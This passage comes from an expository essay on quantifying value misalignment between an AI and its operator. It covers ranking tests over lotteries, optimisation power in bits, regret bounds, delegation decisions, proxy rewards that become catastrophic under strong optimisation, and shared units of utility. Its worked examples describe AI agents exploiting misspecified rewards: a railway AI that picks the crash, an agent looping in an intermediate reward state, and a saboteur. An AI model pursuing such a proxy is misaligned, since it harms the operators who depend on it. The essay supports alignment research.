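The rankings so far cover only sure outcomes, so they leave out attitudes to risk. A ranks the five outcomes just as H does, but unlike H, it would prefer P for certain to an 89% chance of Best and an 11% chance of Worst. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *How to measure optimisation power* compares an investor who maximises expected dollars with one who maximises the expected logarithm of dollars. Both rank sure amounts the same way. Suppose each can have either $2,000 or a gamble with equal chances of paying $100 and $10,000. The first investor takes the gamble because it pays $5,050 on average. The second takes the $2,000 because, to that investor, the gamble is worth only as much as a sure $1,000.

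Applying the tests to lotteries as well makes them exact. Denti's proof covers the original formula, and Skalse and colleagues' argument about policies extends the result to the other two tests. Suppose H and an AI agree about the best and worst outcomes, and let α and β be their indifference probabilities for some other outcome x. If α and β differ, consider the gamble that yields the best outcome with probability (α + β)/2 and the worst otherwise. The agent with the lower indifference probability prefers the gamble to x, and the other prefers x. So if there are no reversals, α must equal β for every outcome, and the two utility functions are the same up to unit and zero. In the earlier example with H, A and the outcome P, this gamble is the 70% chance of Best that H accepted and A refused.

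All three tests then give nearly the same result. Assuming that H isn't indifferent to everything, an AI with any preferences passes only if they are exactly H's. A and B both fail, and so do proxies that look safe when we consider only sure outcomes. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A robot rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom never strictly reverses the owner's ranking of which sets of rooms to clean. But once we allow lotteries, it prefers a 50% chance of cleaning the attic, and otherwise cleaning nothing, to cleaning the kitchen for certain, while the owner prefers the kitchen.

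Skalse and colleagues prove that we can't avoid this by considering only the policies an AI is likely to adopt, such as those it finds nearly optimal. This holds however close to optimal we require the policies to be. The running example shows why. One lottery has a 90% chance of Best and a 10% chance of P, and another has a 97% chance of Best and a 3% chance of Worst. A gives them 0.99 and 0.97, so it considers both nearly ideal and prefers the first. H gives them 0.95 and 0.97, so it prefers the second.

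Skalse and colleagues argue that when the list of policies is finite, every reward function has a nontrivial counterpart that ranks the policies differently but never strictly reverses the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that, roughly, the policies must differ in more than one respect. For instance, if the only lotteries on the list are gambles between Best and Worst, they differ only in the chance of Best, so every agent ranks them as H does, in reverse, or all equally. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a list of two policies, the best one for the learned reward and a reference policy, and proves that under certain conditions the learned reward doesn't reverse their true order. This guarantee is useful for that one decision, but it implies very little about how the learned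 and true rewards compare on other policies.

Two agents may also rank policies differently because they predict different outcomes. Lotteries have stated probabilities, but an AI has to predict what a policy will lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the no-reversal test to two models of the environment instead of two reward functions, and proves that reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. So an AI with H's preferences may still rank two policies in the wrong order because its predictions are wrong. A reversal is therefore evidence of different goals only if both agents accept the same probabilities.

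### How much two agents disagree about lotteries

A test that almost every AI fails isn't much use for choosing between them, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". We can instead measure the share of pairs of lotteries that H and an AI rank in opposite orders. There are infinitely many pairs, so we need a rule for how much each kind of pair counts. Two simple rules lead back to the two normalisations.

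For the first, we pick one of the five outcomes at random and a number p uniformly at random between 0 and 1. We then ask each agent to choose between that outcome for certain and a gamble with probability p of Best and 1 − p of Worst. H takes the gamble when p is above H's indifference probability, and the AI takes it when p is above its own. They disagree when p falls between the two, and the chance of that is the difference between the two indifference probabilities. Averaged over the five outcomes, H disagrees with A 24% of the time and with B 14% of the time, so B is closer. These percentages equal the mean gaps found with range normalisation.

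For the second, we start from a lottery that gives every outcome some chance and move a little probability between outcomes, with every direction of change equally likely. An agent's five utilities, after subtracting their mean, form a vector in five-dimensional space. The agent welcomes a change if the change's direction is less than 90° from this vector. Two agents therefore disagree about a share of the changes equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180°. The cosine of that angle is the correlation between their utilities. A's correlation of 0.850 with H gives an angle of 31.8°, so A and H disagree about 17.7% of changes. B's correlation of 0.819 with H gives 35.0°, or 19.4% of changes. A is now closer to H, as it was under variance normalisation.

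Both rules use only the agents' rankings of lotteries, so comparing rankings still leaves us with the choice we faced with numbers. But the choice is easier to think about, since H can ask which pairs of lotteries are likely to come up. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about policies, where counting misordered pairs seems to require assumptions about how likely the AI is to encounter each policy. They add that some reversals matter much less than others. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters if its reward function undervalues doing so. They also suggest ignoring reversals that harm the operator less than some threshold, but that requires measuring the harm.

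### Optimisation power

A ranking can also provide a score for a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, by its own ranking, and count how many times we would have to halve 1 to get that fraction. This is the optimisation power in bits:

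optimisation power = −log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good)

Achieving the second-best of eight equally weighted outcomes gives a fraction of 1/4, or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result gives about 20 bits.

The score needs only a ranking and a weight for each outcome, so it doesn't change with the unit or zero of a utility function. The difference between two agents' scores is therefore definite, but it doesn't measure how much more one agent likes an outcome than the other does. Suppose the five outcomes have equal weight and the AI brings about P. H ranks four of the five at least as high as P, which gives a score of 0.32 bits. B ranks only Best and P that high, which gives 1.32 bits. The difference is 1 bit, and it would still be 1 bit if B valued P at 0.51 instead of 0.85. The opening post of *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the score measures how hard a solution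 is to find, not how good it is. There is no reason to fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better.

The weights matter as much as they do for percentile ranks. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, suggests weighting outcomes by how likely they would be without the agent. In a comment on the review, someone puts the chance that a room would be tidy without a robot at 1 in 2,048. A robot that tidies the room then scores 11 bits, but it would score only 1 bit if the chance were 1 in 2. Another commenter imagines a ranking that puts the laws of physics continuing to hold above a huge number of ways of breaking them. If all outcomes have equal weight, anything with that ranking scores extremely well by doing nothing.

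When outcomes depend on chance, a ranking may not determine which agent did better. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) gives the example of one agent that gets its best or third-best outcome with equal probability and another that gets its second-best 99% of the time and its fourth-best otherwise. The post calls numbering the ranks and averaging the numbers "an unjustified hack". Averaging bits is no better. H is indifferent between P and a coin toss between Best and Worst, but by H's ranking P earns 0.32 bits and the coin toss earns 1.16 on average.

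Yudkowsky suggests using a utility function to score whole plans by how improbably high their expected utility is among all possible plans. This respects attitudes to risk, but it needs weights for the plans. Suppose the plans are gambles between Best and Worst, with every probability equally likely. H ranks half of them at least as high as P, and A ranks a tenth of them at least as high. P then scores 1 bit for H and 3.32 bits for A. These scores are the range-normalised utilities of 0.5 and 0.9 rewritten as −log2(1 − u).

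*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to score single outcomes using utilities directly, so that second place out of three counts for more when it is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than last. Its formula replaces the fraction of outcomes with a fraction of expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, so unit and zero cancel. The paper rejects this formula because an impossible outcome can still change the score. With equal weights, B's score for P is 0.43 bits. Listing Z, the outcome that destroys H's business, with probability zero raises it to 0.96 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the formula's score approaches 1.32 bits, the score from the ranking alone, although the paper describes it as falling without limit.

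Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether a score that is unaffected by rescaling utilities could be compared across utility functions. One commenter imagined two identical agents, one with an easy goal and the other with an impossible one, and asked whether they should score the same because they are equally capable, or differently because only one succeeds. That commenter would compare only agents with the same utility function. Someone replied that the agent with the easy goal would probably score higher and that this could be unfair, but saw no reason to give up on such a score.

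H can follow the stricter advice by using H's own ranking to score every AI's results. The scores are then comparable, but they reflect ability as well as goals. An AI with exactly H's preferences that achieves only P scores 0.32 bits, while A scores 2.32 bits if it achieves Best.

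## Measuring what the operator loses

An operator cares about an AI's goals mostly because of what the AI will do. H can therefore leave A's utilities out of the calculation, look only at what A chooses, and work out how much better H could have done. Decision theorists call this loss regret:

regret = U_H(best available option) − U_H(the AI's choice)

For example, when A chooses P for certain over the gamble with a 70% chance of Best, H gets 0.5 instead of 0.7, so the regret is 0.2.

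A's utility function enters only through A's choice, which is the same whatever unit and zero we use for A. Because regret is a difference between two of H's own utilities, H's zero cancels but H's unit remains. This doesn't matter when one operator compares several AIs, since a change of unit multiplies every AI's regret by the same number. To remove the unit as well, we can divide by H's range over the available options:

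normalised regret = [U_H(best) − U_H(AI's choice)] / [U_H(best) − U_H(worst)]

### Between the worst and the best

Game theory has a version of the same measure. Two players with identical payoffs seem fully aligned, and two players whose payoffs always add up to the same total seem fully opposed, but it is less obvious how to score the games in between. One answer holds H's own strategy fixed and locates H's expected payoff between the lowest and the highest that the other player could have given H:

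score = [H's payoff − lowest possible] / [highest possible − lowest possible]

This measure is 1 minus the normalised regret, where the options are the other player's strategies. If the other player always plays its own best reply, the measure equals 1 when the two players' payoffs are identical and 0 when they sum to a constant.

Two players' scores towards each other can differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If H cooperates and the other player defects, H gets 0 but would have got 3 had the other player cooperated, so the other player's score towards H is 0. H's score towards the other player is 1, because the other player gets 5 and would have got only 1 if H had defected.

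The formula is undefined when the other player can't affect H's payoff. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and H wins if the sides match. If H picks a side at random, H wins half the time whatever the other player does, and the score is 0 divided by 0. It is better to leave the score undefined than to call this perfect alignment, because the other player can neither harm H nor help H.

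A high score also doesn't show that the other player wants what H wants. A parent who deliberately loses to a child at chess scores 1, although the rules of chess give the two players opposed payoffs. The score describes one choice in one situation. We could apply it to everything an AI does by treating the AI's whole program as a single strategy, but a high score would then show little more than that H expects to benefit from the AI.

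Some studies divide the utility achieved by the best possible utility. This ratio doesn't depend on the unit of utility, but it still depends on where zero is set. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare possible results of the US heart-transplant system. They used the answers to work out how much weight each person gives to six objectives, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. In simulations of April to December 2019, the current US policy achieved a utility of 0.308 and a policy optimised for the average weights achieved 0.441. The best allocation with perfect knowledge of the future would have achieved 0.466, so the ratios are 0.66 and 0.95. Adding 1 to every utility changes the ratios to 0.89 and 0.98 but leaves everyone's preferences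 the same. The published ratios rely on giving a utility of 0 to a system with every objective at the bottom of its scale.

### Which choices the AI faces

If A and B can choose freely among the five outcomes, both choose Best and have a regret of 0. One definition of alignment considers only this kind of choice. It scores an AI by how desirable, by human values, the world that its utility function ranks highest is. A and B get a perfect score, while the saboteur, whose favourite outcome is Worst, gets the lowest. The definition suits an AI powerful enough to bring about whatever it likes most. It ignores the AI's preferences among all other outcomes, which matter when Best is unavailable.

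Suppose instead that each AI must choose between a partial result for certain and a gamble with probability p of Best and 1 − p of Worst. A takes P whenever p is below 0.9, but H prefers the gamble whenever p is above 0.5. Between those values H loses p − 0.5, which approaches 0.40 as p approaches 0.9. The same is true of A's choices with Q and R. B takes P whenever p is below 0.85, so H's loss approaches 0.35 as p approaches 0.85. With Q, B gambles whenever p is above 0.15, so H loses 0.5 − p when p is between 0.15 and 0.5, and this loss approaches 0.35 as p falls towards 0.15. B and H agree about R. The largest loss is therefore 0.40 with A and 0.35 with B.

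To find the largest loss over all pairs of lotteries, let k be any positive number and define

D = U_H − kU_AI

If the AI finds L at least as good as M, then kU_AI(L) is at least kU_AI(M). H's loss from getting L instead of M, U_H(M) − U_H(L), is therefore at most D(M) − D(L), which can't exceed the highest value of D minus the lowest. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves this limit for any finite set of options and any two objectives, one serving as a proxy for the other. Csaky stresses that the difference has to be nearly constant over the whole set, and that a small difference at the chosen option is not enough.

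With k = 1, D for A is 0 at Best and Worst and −0.4 at P, Q and R, so H can never lose more than 0.4. When the choice is between P and a gamble with just under a 90% chance of Best, H's loss approaches 0.4 as that chance approaches 90%.

For B, with the same k, D ranges from −0.35 at P to 0.35 at Q, so the limit is 0.70. But B's choices don't depend on its unit, so every k gives a valid limit and we can use the lowest limit. With k = 10/17, D is 7/17 at Best and Q, half that at R, and 0 at P and Worst, so H's loss is at most 7/17, or about 0.41.

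One pair of lotteries that reaches this limit is P for certain and a gamble with an 82.4% chance of Best and a 17.6% chance of Q. B values both at 0.85, while H values P at 0.5 and the gamble at 0.912. If the chance of Best is very slightly lower, B chooses P. H loses more from this than from any choice B makes between a sure outcome and a Best-or-Worst gamble, because B overrates P and underrates Q at the same time. Over all pairs of lotteries, H can lose up to 0.40 with A and 0.41 with B, so A is slightly safer.

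D fixes two problems with the raw gap. Constants added to either agent's utilities cancel when we subtract the lowest value from the highest. We also don't need to know the "right" unit for the AI, because the lowest limit over all units depends only on the AI's preferences.

Adding Z, the outcome that destroys H's business, makes the difference between the AIs much larger. B is indifferent between Worst and an even chance of Best or Z, but H values that gamble at −4. If B takes the gamble, H loses 4, which is ten times the most H could lose from A.

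A guarantee about regret therefore holds only for the choices it covers. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) define alignment relative to an environment. A robot is ε-value aligned in an environment if, from every state, its expected return under the human's reward function is within ε of the best possible. They also prove that, under certain conditions, observing the robot's policy in two specially designed environments is enough to verify alignment across infinitely many. Zilberstein and colleagues address this limit by asking people about hypothetical results as well as achievable ones, since changes in donor supply or clinical practice will change what is achievable.

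### Worst cases, averages and ties

Dividing a loss by the range of H's utilities over the available options can make a small loss look total. When there are only two options and H isn't indifferent between them, the AI's choice is either the best or the worst available, so normalised regret is always 0 or 1. The loss of 0.2 from choosing P over the 70% gamble becomes 1, and so would a loss of 0.001. It is better to divide every loss by one fixed range, such as the difference between H's utilities for Best and Worst.

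Someone still has to choose that range, as with range normalisation. If it starts at Z instead of Worst, H's range is ten times as long and the loss of 0.40 becomes 0.04. But only H's range matters here, so the change shrinks the figures for A and B in the same proportion. It can't reverse the order of those figures unless it also changes the choices A and B face.

An operator who expects to rely on an AI many times may care more about the average loss than the largest. We can calculate the average using the random choices from our earlier comparison of rankings, each between one of the five outcomes and a gamble with probability p of Best. If H and the AI have indifference probabilities h and a for the outcome, H loses the distance from p to h whenever p falls between h and a. Averaged over all values of p, the loss is (a − h)²/2. A's average loss is therefore (3 × 0.08)/5 = 0.048, and B's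 is (2 × 0.06125)/5 = 0.0245. These are half the mean squared gaps of 0.096 and 0.049 that we found earlier, so once we range-normalise both agents, the mean squared gap is twice H's average loss.

For the small random changes to a lottery in the same comparison, we can calculate the average loss from ρ, the correlation between H's utilities and the AI's. After subtracting their mean, we can split H's utilities into a part that points the same way as the AI's and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles averages to zero over all the changes the AI accepts, so H gets, on average, a share ρ of what H would gain by deciding alone. A forfeits 15.0% of that gain and B forfeits 18.1%.

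| What the AI decides | H's loss with A | H's loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| Sure outcome or Best-or-Worst gamble, largest loss | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Sure outcome or Best-or-Worst gamble, average loss | 0.048 | 0.0245 |
| Any two lotteries, largest loss | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Small random changes, average share of gain lost | 15.0% | 18.1% |

B is better in the second and third rows, and A is better in the last two. The ranking still depends on which decisions the AI will make, and now also on whether H fears one large loss more than many small ones.

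Regret also depends on what an AI does when it is indifferent. An AI that cares about nothing might choose Best or Worst, so its regret could be anything from 0 to 1. Brown and colleagues discuss the equivalent case of a robot whose reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They call a robot exactly aligned only if every policy that is optimal under its own reward function is also optimal under the human's. A robot that has behaved perfectly so far can fail this test, because it may have had no reason to prefer the good behaviour.

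### Poor judgement and useful disagreement

Regret can make an incompetent AI look misaligned. Suppose an AI has H's preferences but wrongly believes that the 70% gamble has only a 40% chance of Best. Like A, it chooses P, so H's regret is 0.2 in both cases.

Similarly, in the transplant simulations, the optimised policy fell 0.025 short of perfect foresight, even though Zilberstein and colleagues trained it on the same utility function they used to judge it. A simpler policy that always chose the patient predicted to gain the most life years fell 0.036 short. The optimised policy had most of that shortfall too, so it would be a mistake to blame all of it on the simpler goal.

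An operator H deciding whether to use an AI may not need to separate its goals from its ability. H needs to know whether the AI will do better than H would, not whether it will make the best available choice. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this decision, considering how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how close its goals are to H's, and its "reach", meaning which options it has. The value of delegating is measured in H's utilities alone.

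In one example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, for an average of 2, or leave it shut and get 0. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain, but his goals differ from hers. The paper describes his utility as Alice's plus a constant, either 4 or −3 with equal probability, but adds the constant only to the value of opening the box and leaves the value of not opening it at 0. This makes Bob too eager or too reluctant to open the box, whereas adding the constant to every outcome would not affect his choice.

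Another box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Bob again learns one amount it doesn't contain, but his utility for each amount is the square root of its size, negative for losses. The table gives Alice's average result in both examples.

| Possible contents | Alice decides | Bob decides, with Alice's goals | Bob decides, with his own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 3, 8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
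| −$400, $25, $100, $225 | $0 | $29.17 | $22.92 |

In the first case, Alice gains 0.33 from Bob's information but loses 0.42 because his goals differ from hers, so she should decide for herself. In the second, she loses $6.25 because of his goals but gains much more from his information. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate even if Bob charges $50. However, the score they give Bob in the main text leaves out his fee, and Alice should refuse to pay more than $22.92.

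The options available to each agent can matter even if Bob knows and wants exactly what Alice does. In a third example, Alice can reach three boxes, and Bob can reach the same three plus two better ones. If each agent is equally likely to face any of the boxes it can reach, Alice gets 0.67 on average by deciding for herself and 1.90 by delegating. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she could gain even from a Bob who tries to minimise her payoff, if his worst option for her is better than her best. Low regret compared with what H could do alone is therefore weak evidence that an AI shares H's goals.

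The conditions are much stricter if Alice wants to delegate every decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating is never worse for her, in expectation, than deciding for herself if and only if the following holds. Once she learns what the AI believes and wants, whenever she strictly prefers one act to another, the AI does too. They assume that both agents maximise expected utility, and that:

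- the AI is certain of its own beliefs and utilities;
- for any two available acts, doing one if some event happens and the other if it doesn't is also an available act;
- two acts each guarantee a fixed result, and Alice prefers one of these results to the other;
- when the AI is indifferent between two options, it might choose either.

The condition is the strict version of the ranking test, applied to acts with uncertain results. If Alice and the AI also agree on the probabilities, and the acts are varied enough, only an AI with exactly her preferences passes.

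Alice can accept more disagreement with an AI if it makes a narrower set of decisions. Suppose she thinks rain is 50% likely and knows that the AI will put it at either 60% or 40%, but believes it is so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. She should let it decide any simple bet on rain, whatever the price. Yet if a $1 payout on rain costs $0.90 and the AI's estimate is 60%, the AI would decline the bet, while Alice would want to take it if she knew the estimate.

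### Losses under strong optimisation

A small measured difference between two utility functions may lead to a large loss if the AI searches hard for the option it ranks highest. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies this with a human value function f and an AI value function g. Training guarantees that g is close to f in some respect. The AI then optimises g with increasing power, which concentrates probability on states where g is near its maximum.

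They call g η-catastrophic if the expected value of f ends up no higher than η, whatever the starting probabilities and optimisation method. The humans' regret is then at least the highest value of f minus η. (The paper calls this the maximum regret, but its definition makes it the minimum.) If η is the lowest value of f, they call g catastrophic.

In the finite model, f and g lie on a shared scale from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. Training guarantees that they differ in at most a certain share of states. If no state scores a perfect 1 for the humans, and they aren't indifferent between all states, a catastrophic g can meet the guarantee if the guarantee allows even one difference. If some states are perfect, and f takes at least three values, the guarantee must allow at least one more difference than there are perfect states before a catastrophic g can meet it.

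Because H has only one perfect outcome, an agent that differs from H at just two outcomes can make H lose everything. The saboteur, for example, gives P, Q and R the same 0.5 that H does and differs from H only at Best and Worst, which are 40% of the outcomes. B also differs from H at 40% of the outcomes, and A differs at 60%. When the agent can choose any outcome, H loses nothing with A or B and everything with the saboteur.

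The first of these results depends heavily on the shared scale. In the paper's railway example, the humans value four settings of a junction at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The AI agrees except that it values the crash at 1, so the two differ in one state out of four. After range normalisation, the humans' values are 1, 0.78, 0.44 and 0, and the AI's are 0.83, 0.5, 0 and 1, so they differ in all four. The regret is the same because the AI still chooses the crash.

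A second model avoids this dependence by using range-normalised, continuous functions on a continuous set of states. Training guarantees that the probability of a difference greater than α at a randomly sampled state is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic g exists however small α and β are. Roughly, they take f and add a thin spike that raises its worst state to 1. A strong enough optimiser finds this spike even though sampling almost never does.

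Under Csaky's limit, the loss cannot exceed 2α if f and g differ by at most α in every state. But the guarantee covers only most states, so f and g can differ completely in the rest. Similarly, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies systems that keep the highest-scoring of several outputs, and derives a limit on regret that grows with the reward model's largest error. The limit from delegation games avoids this problem only by becoming looser as the number of outcomes grows.

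These theorems show that catastrophic value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that the spike in their proof isn't particularly natural, and that estimating its likelihood would require assumptions about which functions training tends to find. They suggest limiting optimisation, for instance with a quantiliser, which chooses at random from the top fraction of options instead of always choosing the best. If the spike covers one option in 10,000 and the quantiliser chooses uniformly from the top 1%, the chance of disaster is at most 1%.

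In their last model, the AI cares about everything the humans care about but trades these things off differently. A restaurant's AI, for example, might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the possible results are bounded, an η-catastrophic g of this kind exists exactly when the humans value some undominated result at η or less. Serving the most meals possible with no customer satisfaction is undominated, because any gain in satisfaction would mean fewer meals. An AI that wants more of both may therefore choose it. This model does not require comparing the two agents' units, because it assumes only that each prefers more of every attribute.

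*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a severe loss doesn't require an artificial spike. Its agent spends long periods in a common state with no reward, then passes through an intermediate state with reward −1 to reach a goal with reward M. Suppose each stay in the common state lasts 100 steps on average and M is 100. Repeating the cycle then earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 in the intermediate state, because people value being on the way to the goal. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while repeating the cycle earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

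In general, they measure how much the learned reward mixes the true reward with the value of the future rewards a state leads to. This measure doesn't depend on the unit or zero of either reward function, so it is as well defined as a normalised distance. But they prove that any amount of mixing, however small, makes the agent do as badly as possible if M is large enough and the agent can leave the common state only rarely.

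### Adding up several operators' losses

Regret avoids comparing H's unit with A's, but the problem returns when an AI has two operators, as it did in delegation games. Suppose the only options are x, where H loses 0.3 and a second operator, J, loses nothing, and y, where J loses 0.4 and H loses nothing. The total loss is smaller with x, but doubling H's utilities makes it smaller with y. Choosing the option with the smaller maximum loss gives the same reversal. With only two options, normalised regret would make both losses equal to 1, but treating those losses as equally serious is itself an interpersonal comparison.

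Zilberstein and colleagues made such a comparison when they averaged their participants' preferences. They scaled each objective from 0 to 1 and made each person's six weights add up to 1. This treats moving every objective from the bottom of its scale to the top as worth the same to everyone, which is range normalisation over hypothetical results. Averaging the weights maximises welfare, as they say it does, only if those equal ranges are the right way to compare people.

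Their method for learning preferences also uses a second scale, on which the squares of a person's weights add up to 1. Both scales represent each individual's preferences equally well, but averaging on one can recommend a different policy from averaging on the other. Suppose one participant cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and fairness. Survival gets 75% of the average weight if the weights add up to 1, but about 71% if their squares do. Averaging on the first scale therefore ranks a policy that improves survival by 0.10 above one that improves fairness by 0.27, while averaging on the second reverses the order.

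## Looking for a unit that both agents share

Subtracting H's utility from A's requires an exchange rate between one utility scale and another, as does averaging several operators' preferences. The agents' preferences over lotteries don't supply that rate, but something else might.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that there was no way to compare two people's satisfactions, because introspection doesn't let one person measure what goes on in another's mind. Most economists came to agree with him, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which argues against his view. In a 1957 textbook on game theory, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described the problem as one of measurement. Two people's utilities could share a unit if both people could measure some "outside thing", much as two thermometers can measure the same melting ice, but Luce and Raiffa could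 find no such thing.

### Imagining being the other agent

The economist John Harsanyi replied that people do compare satisfactions, by imagining themselves in someone else's place with that person's tastes. Suppose a judge has preferences over being a given agent in a given outcome, and that these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. When imagining being H, the judge ranks lotteries as H does, and when imagining being A, as A does. The judge's utilities must then have the form

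W(H, x) = c_H U_H(x) + d_H

W(A, x) = c_A U_A(x) + d_A

where c_H and c_A are positive. The ratio of c_A to c_H is the missing exchange rate, and the judge's choices reveal it. Suppose the judge has an even chance of becoming H or A, and is indifferent between H getting Best while A gets Worst and the reverse. Then c_H = c_A, so the journey from Worst to Best counts equally for both agents.

A second judge might give A's preferences only a tenth of the weight that the first judge gives them. The first judge would conclude that A gains more than H from a move from Worst to P (0.9 versus 0.5), while the second would conclude that A gains less (0.09 versus 0.5). Anyone using Harsanyi's method therefore needs a reason to expect judges to agree.

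Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, concluded that the weights may be objective or rest on value judgements, depending on how much we know about the individuals. He also thought it unjustified to suppose a hidden difference between two people who are alike in every relevant observable way. That argument is reasonable for two humans, who share a biology and much of their upbringing, but it helps little with an AI, because a system with a different construction and history may make human-like choices for quite different reasons. More knowledge might not produce agreement either, since two people could know exactly what caused A's preferences and still disagree about how much they would mind being A with those preferences unsatisfied.

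A judge who thinks that nothing matters to an AI would set c_A to 0. All of A's outcomes would then have the same value, and A would look the same as an AI with any other goals. The exchange rate in Harsanyi's method measures how much it matters whether A is satisfied. This is important for deciding what we owe A, but H can learn little from it about how far A's goals are from H's.

### Changes that both agents can measure

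Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote Luce and Raiffa's remark and propose a candidate for the outside thing. They call it a virtual commodity. It is a rule that turns any state of affairs x into another, φ_t(x), which we read as x with t more units of the commodity. Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding t units and then s units must have the same effect as adding t + s units at once. The commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

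u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t

whenever it is possible to add t units to x. Two agents' utilities are comparable, on this definition, if one commodity is a unit for both.

Money plays this role in the simplest case. Suppose H and A care about the dollars left in a project's budget, m, and the hours spent on testing, n. Their utilities are

U_H = m + 20√n

U_A = m + 60√n

Economists call such utilities quasilinear because they are linear in one good, here money. Another $5 in the budget raises both utilities by 5, however much money and testing there is already. Increasing testing from 4 hours to 9 raises H's utility by 20 and A's by 60, so A gains three times as much as H, measured in dollars. If we multiplied A's utilities by 10, an extra $5 would add 50 to them, and the dollar would no longer be their unit. We can still add any constant to either function without changing the shared unit, so the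 two agents have no common zero.

Caradonna and Raines prove that every sufficiently smooth utility function has some unit of this kind, and that choosing the unit fixes the function up to an additive constant. This solves one problem with the raw gap. If an AI has exactly H's preferences and shares a unit with H, its utilities must equal H's plus a constant. We therefore can't write them as ten times H's, and the AI's gains always equal H's.

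Two agents can each have a unit of utility without sharing one. Roughly, their utility functions share a unit if, from every state, some small change would raise both at the same rate. H and the saboteur, whose utilities are 1 − H, fail this test however we scale them, because every change that raises H's utility lowers the saboteur's. They therefore have no shared unit, even though this is a case where H would most like to know the size of the gap.

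H, A and B share units because all three welcome some of the same changes. For agents who maximise expected utility, one kind of virtual commodity is a shift of probability from some outcomes to others in fixed proportions. To express an agent's utilities in this unit, we divide them by the utility the agent would gain from one full shift. The next table does this for three shifts. It gives the average difference, over the five outcomes, between H's gain from Worst and each AI's.

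| One unit is a shift from | H's, A's and B's original gains from it | A's gap from H | B's gap from H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to Best | 1, 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Worst to P | 0.5, 0.9, 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| P to Best | 0.5, 0.1, 0.15 | 6.4 | 2.3 |

The first row repeats the result of range normalisation. B is closer to H in the first and third rows, but A is closer in the second, although all three shifts meet Caradonna and Raines's definition equally well.

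The other basic kind of commodity multiplies the probability of every outcome except the worst by the same factor, and takes the extra probability from the worst. Measured in this commodity, an agent's utility for a lottery is the logarithm of the lottery's expected utility minus the utility of the worst outcome, with the subtraction done first. Moving from P to Best is worth ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 to H and ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 to A. These logarithms rank lotteries correctly, but they are not vNM utilities, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Caradonna and Raines prove that if a group's preferences are varied enough, every unit its members share is one of these two kinds or a mixture of them.

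They also prove that a planner who uses only comparisons in the shared unit, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's axioms, must add up everybody's utilities. Three well-known ways of combining preferences are this sum in different units. Suppose H and a second operator, J, agree about the best and worst outcomes and must choose between x and y. On a scale from 0 to 1, H's utilities are 0.9 for x and 0.5 for y, and J's are 0.2 and 0.5.

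| Shared unit | Method | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from worst to best | Relative utilitarianism (sum of range-normalised utilities) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Shift from worst to x | Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights 1/0.9 and 1/0.2 | 2.0 | 3.06 |
| Equal scaling of everything but the worst | Nash welfare (product of gains over the worst) | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The first method picks x and the other two pick y. Caradonna and Raines explain that Harsanyi's theorem left the weights in his sum open because each possible shift gives its own weights. They accept that choosing among the units takes further economic or ethical considerations, and they don't claim that the resulting numbers measure what anyone feels. Agents like H and A have too many outside things to choose from, whereas Luce and Raiffa's difficulty was that none seemed to be available.

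### Fixing the value of one good

A more direct idea is to pick one good, give it a value of 1 for every agent, and measure everything else against it. This can go wrong. In an example from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, someone thinks it equally likely that a human life is worth the same as a chicken's and that it is worth a million times as much.

| | Human fixed at 1 | Chicken fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
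| Value of the other life if the two are equal | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the other life if a human is worth a million chickens | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| Average value of the other life | 0.5000005 | 500,000.5 |
| Chickens per human, on average | about 2 | about 500,000 |

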